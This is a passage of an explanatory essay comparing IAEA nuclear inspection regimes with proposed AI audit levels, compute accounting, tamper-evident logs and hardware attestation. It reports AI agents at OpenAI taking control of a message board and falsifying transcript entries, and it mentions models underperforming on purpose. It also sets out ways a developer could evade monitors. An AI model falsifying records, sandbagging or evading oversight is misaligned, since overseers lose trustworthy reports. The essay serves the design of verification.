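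The IAEA had the legal right to look further. Its agreements covered all nuclear material in a country, and their drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what a state reported. The agency could also request special inspections of undeclared places. In practice, though, it judged each declared facility separately and didn't ask what else the country might have. An AI auditor makes the same mistake by testing only a company's flagship model, however carefully.

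### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA began strengthening its methods in 1993. Its existing agreements allowed some new measures, including satellite images and certain kinds of sampling. Others needed new legal authority, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that states could add to their agreements, and by March 2023, 141 states had such a protocol in force.

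The table describes the version for 13 EU states, from the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998).

| Addition | What the state has to do | Why inspectors rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | Describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, related research, exports of specialized equipment and plans for the next ten years | A lie has to agree with many more records, some of them kept by other countries |
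| Access to more places | Admit inspectors to any place on a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting there | The state doesn't choose the building and has little time to clear it |
| Environmental sampling | Let inspectors take samples at places the IAEA names, including undeclared ones | The evidence comes from the activity itself, not from anyone's account of it |

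Export declarations give the IAEA a second source of information. If one country reports selling specialized equipment to another, the IAEA can ask the buyer to confirm it. A state that wants to hide a purchase therefore needs the seller to lie as well.

Of the inspection methods, sampling relies least on the inspected state. Handling uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can determine from these particles how far the uranium was enriched. A government that can replace a document in minutes still can't be sure it has removed every particle from a building.

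The protocol still gives the state some protection. The IAEA has to give its reasons in writing and usually has to let the state explain an inconsistency first. The state may send people to accompany the inspectors, provided these escorts don't delay the inspectors. The protocol also has a loophole. A state that is "unable" to admit inspectors to an undeclared place need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means.

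These wider powers let the IAEA say whether its conclusion covers all of a country's nuclear material or only what the country declared. At the end of 2020 it was applying both kinds of agreement in 131 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 of them. In the other 59 it concluded this only for declared material and was still looking for any undeclared material. AI audits could copy this at no cost by stating whether a finding covers all the company's models or only those it showed the auditor.

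### Iran and the need for consent or force

Iran was applying the protocol provisionally in 2020 but later stopped. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. A second war began in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

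The IAEA therefore doesn't know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. With further enrichment it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency also can't locate an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but that day's attacks prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

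Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 13 November his agency asked only for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister refused access until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

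In September the IAEA's board used its main sanction, referring Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, a partisan source that opposes the decision. Iranian lawmakers responded with a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Even nuclear inspection, the most developed inspection system in the world, needs either consent or force. In Iraq, inspectors had what one of them, in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, called "dream conditions for verification", but those conditions depended on a ceasefire Iraq had accepted after losing a war. When North Korea refused access to two suspicious sites in 1993, the IAEA's board could only report the refusal to the Security Council. In Iran, force made inspection harder. Bombing destroyed or badly damaged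 the enrichment plants, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium.

This objection is right about access, but inspection can still be useful when a state refuses it. A reader of the IAEA's announcement in November 1990 could easily have believed that Iraq had no secret programme, whereas nobody now thinks the IAEA has verified Iran's uranium. As Libnanews points out, a failure to verify doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything, but other governments learn from it that they can't rely on the old figures. Outsiders can also learn a little without permission. Grossi said in October that the agency, presumably using satellite images, had seen no sign of rebuilding at the damaged sites.

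An AI company is easier to compel than a state because it has no army, and a government with the right law can send officials into a data centre on its own territory. The Iranian problem would return if two countries wanted to check each other's AI companies, or if a government didn't want to know what its leading company was doing.

### Four levels of AI audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from an ordinary model test to something like an arms control treaty. They say the highest level should give "treaty-grade" confirmation.

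| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment, and any model the company doesn't mention |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some internal signals, samples of logs and training data, records of how the company allocates computing, and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from written policy | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment and undisclosed training |
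| AAL-3, high | Several years; the weights of every model, all training data, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams with full access, including to buildings and hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret models without safeguards | Entirely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

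Auditors' methods change with their access. At AAL-1, auditors run private tests and read what the company provides. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's own tests, look for models that underperform on purpose, and check statistically that the audited model matches the one customers use. AAL-3 adds automatic monitoring of models and computing, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, they also test the monitoring by trying to cheat it and by taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

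AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors don't assume that the company is honest. At AAL-1, they take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they gather most of their own evidence but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical. AAL-3 auditors make neither assumption, though they do assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very skeptical government would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a rich company is determined to cheat.

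Dropping the assumption lets auditors reach broader conclusions. In the proposal's examples, an AAL-2 auditor might confirm that a company followed its release procedure for one model, while an AAL-3 auditor might confirm that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size exists. The IAEA similarly distinguishes between conclusions about declared nuclear material and conclusions about all nuclear material.

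Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these estimates are loose. In January they judged AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and said AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon.

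Those dates now look optimistic. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and access to training records. But the assessment covers only agreed models, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, while AAL-2 calls for interviews across the company. AAL-3 would let auditors examine any system or decision, and no developer has publicly offered that.

### Compute accounting

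Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks. In compute accounting, auditors list a company's chips and check what each one was doing. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' time, little is left for secret work.

The amount of computation that *N* chips can do in time *t* is roughly

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*,

where *s* is a chip's maximum speed and *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they average 40% of that. In a year they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. If auditors can explain 95% of the company's computing, the remaining 5% would still be enough to train six models of that size in secret. To rule out even one, they would have to explain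 all but about 0.8%.

Compute accounting would miss smaller projects. An executive who wanted to give an existing model a hidden loyalty might need only 200 chips for two weeks, or less than 0.01% of the company's yearly computing total. The accounting can therefore set a limit on how large a secret model could be, but it can't show that nobody has tampered with a declared one.

The company could also leave chips off the list, perhaps by renting them abroad through another firm. Auditors could compare the list with the chipmaker's sales records and electricity meter readings, neither of which the company keeps. The power supply at Tarmiya gave inspectors a similar clue. But electricity use shows only that a building is busy, and a company could say that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a new model.

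Early methods exist for checking such claims. A checker could use the *DiFR* method to rerun logged requests on a trusted copy of the model. If the answers match, the checker can estimate how much computing they should have needed and look for a gap. For training, a company could save snapshots at intervals, and an auditor could repeat a randomly chosen stretch to check that it leads from one snapshot to the next. Brundage and colleagues still list such "proof-of-training" among their research priorities. They also warn that compute accounting is hard to do well, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust a company's figures.

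### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can change later without leaving a trace. One way to build it is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, entryₜ).

Here *H* is a hash function, which auditors can also use to fingerprint a model's weights. Editing Monday's entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an outsider who already holds Friday's fingerprint can see that the edited log doesn't match. The company can hand over the fingerprints without revealing anything in the log, which the outsider doesn't need to see until there is a dispute.

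In the August investigation at OpenAI, the investigators could not rule out that the agents had altered old messages on their board. If OpenAI had sent a fingerprint of the board to an outsider each night, the investigators could have checked every message covered by the last fingerprint sent before the agents took control.

Fingerprints would not have shown whether the entries were true when written. Some of the agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, and a log would have preserved the false entries. A company can likewise record a secret training run as routine maintenance, or send the work to machines that keep no log. Brundage and colleagues want the logging software to be open and mathematically verified, so that both sides can confirm it records what it should. Compute accounting would still be needed to find unlogged machines.

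A company could start using fingerprints now at very little cost, which is unusual among AAL-4 methods. An honest company would have good reason to, because if an accident happened, it could prove that it had not edited its records afterward.

### Hardware attestation

A company's own servers report the fingerprint of the model in use, and hardware attestation is meant to make that report trustworthy. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip measures the software and weights loaded on it and signs the result with the key. Anyone can then check the signature against the manufacturer's published records.

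The auditor then has to trust the chipmaker instead of the developer. But the chips sit in the developer's building, often for years, and a developer with skilled engineers could try to extract a key and sign false statements with it. This is why AAL-4 includes taking chips apart. A simpler trick would be to serve most customers the audited model on genuine chips and send a few customers' requests to other machines. All the signatures would be valid, and only a full list of the company's chips would reveal the other machines.

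Trials so far have tested a related use of secure hardware or encryption, which is to let two parties work together without showing each other their secrets. OpenMined, which makes open-source privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. AVERI's encrypted test of Google's Gemini had the same purpose. These trials suggest that an auditor can test a model without receiving its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer, but they don't show that an auditor could confirm what runs across an entire data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

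### Unannounced inspections

Surprise inspections worked in Iraq partly because the magnets used to enrich uranium were too heavy to move quickly. An AI company could copy a model's weights to a few drives, or delete them, before an inspector got past reception. Surprise visits are therefore more useful for checking things that are hard to move. Inspectors could count chips, see how cables connect them, check the seals on monitoring equipment, and interview staff before they had agreed on what to say.

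The company would still control when inspectors could enter. Iraq delayed inspectors for three days, and a company could hide software in much less time. Delaying would help the company less if cryptographic fingerprints of its logs were already stored elsewhere, because inspectors could then tell if files had been deleted.

Another solution is to station inspectors at the company permanently. American regulators already do this at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as a low-technology form of continuous monitoring. OpenAI's embedded assessors may grow into this role, but for now they work for set periods on agreed questions, so the company knows well in advance what they will examine.

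### Several independent teams and rewards for disclosure

AAL-4 requires several audit teams, selected independently and with no shared dependencies. This guards against an auditor who is incompetent, frightened or bribed. If each of three teams has a 50% chance of noticing that a company has supplied false evidence, and they work from separate sources, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. If all three study the same false records, the chance could stay close to 50%, because they may all miss the same thing.

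OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this kind of check because each examines a different subject. If Transluce misjudged OpenAI's alignment tests, METR would have no particular reason to find out. Having several assessors examine the same subject would also be hard at present because few organizations can do the work, and those that can often share donors and former colleagues. Funding from outside the company, which AAL-3 already requires, would help with only some of these problems.

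Brundage and colleagues also propose bounties for people who reveal unaccounted-for computing or theft. A bounty goes further than whistleblower protection because it rewards employees for reporting as well as reducing what they stand to lose. It suits hidden computing especially well, since an employee can name a building and inspectors can count the chips there. The reward would have to be large, since Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and a senior engineer today might have more at stake. Large rewards would also attract false reports, so whoever ran the scheme should pay only after inspectors confirm the claim.

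A company can weaken both the interviews and the bounties by limiting who knows about a project. Even several teams can't interview people they have never heard of, and nobody can claim a bounty for something they haven't seen. Neither measure seems to have been tried at an AI company in the form AAL-4 requires.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers can reasonably object that deep inspection makes theft easier. It adds auditors who could be bribed or hacked and monitoring devices that could give attackers a way into the network. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

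A company can avoid some of this risk by having auditors work only on its premises and by splitting sensitive material among several of them. But an auditor who sees only part of the material is less likely to notice inconsistencies between the parts. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could send a small agreed signal out of a data centre without letting anyone send commands back in. AAL-3 would increase the risk of theft but lower the risk of deception, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well a company already protects its weights.

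Under nuclear inspection rules, states can ask for "managed access", which restricts what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. The UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2005) says this may not stop the IAEA from doing what it must to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete. OpenAI's right to redact the August report had no comparable limit. A contract could include one, letting a company hide how a model works but not whether it exists or what it did.

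Cryptography may eventually make it easier to verify a company's claims without trusting the company. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove a statement about its model, such as that it passed a fixed test, without revealing the model. At present the calculations are too slow for the largest models. The proof also covers only the model the company has committed to, so auditors would still have to check that this is the model in use.

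Cost is probably the weakest objection. A few million dollars a year is little to a company that spends billions on chips, though the estimate may be far too low. The August investigators used about $400,000 of computing in six days just to read transcripts. The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious, because continuous oversight of several companies would need far more of them than now exist. Oversight would also take up the developer's staff time, which a small company could spare less easily than OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend AAL-1 for leading developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, with trials of the higher levels in the meantime.

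### The power it would give governments

Governments would probably have to take part in AAL-4 to enforce it and give auditors access to national security information. A government that could see every large training run would learn which company was ahead and what it planned to do next. Officials could use that knowledge to favour one company, copy its technology or threaten a developer whose executives had criticized them. If the head of state were planning to seize power with AI, the monitoring would show them which systems to take over.

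Inspected parties also worry about who else will read the findings. Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested the IAEA wanted to visit the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but a Chinese developer inspected by Americans, or an American developer inspected by Chinese officials, would have similar suspicions.

A regime could limit these dangers by covering only data centres above a certain size and recording the amount and type of work but not its content. Inspectors could also come from several countries and report to a board on which no government has a majority, as IAEA inspectors report to its 35-nation board. Collecting less would make cheating somewhat easier, since a company could do its secret work in smaller data centres or hide it in the unrecorded content.

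Governments may also exempt themselves. Britain has nuclear weapons, and its version of the protocol mostly covers activities that involve states without them. Governments that design an inspection system for AI would probably want a similar exception for their own military projects. A company that did secret work for its government could then keep that work out of the inspections.
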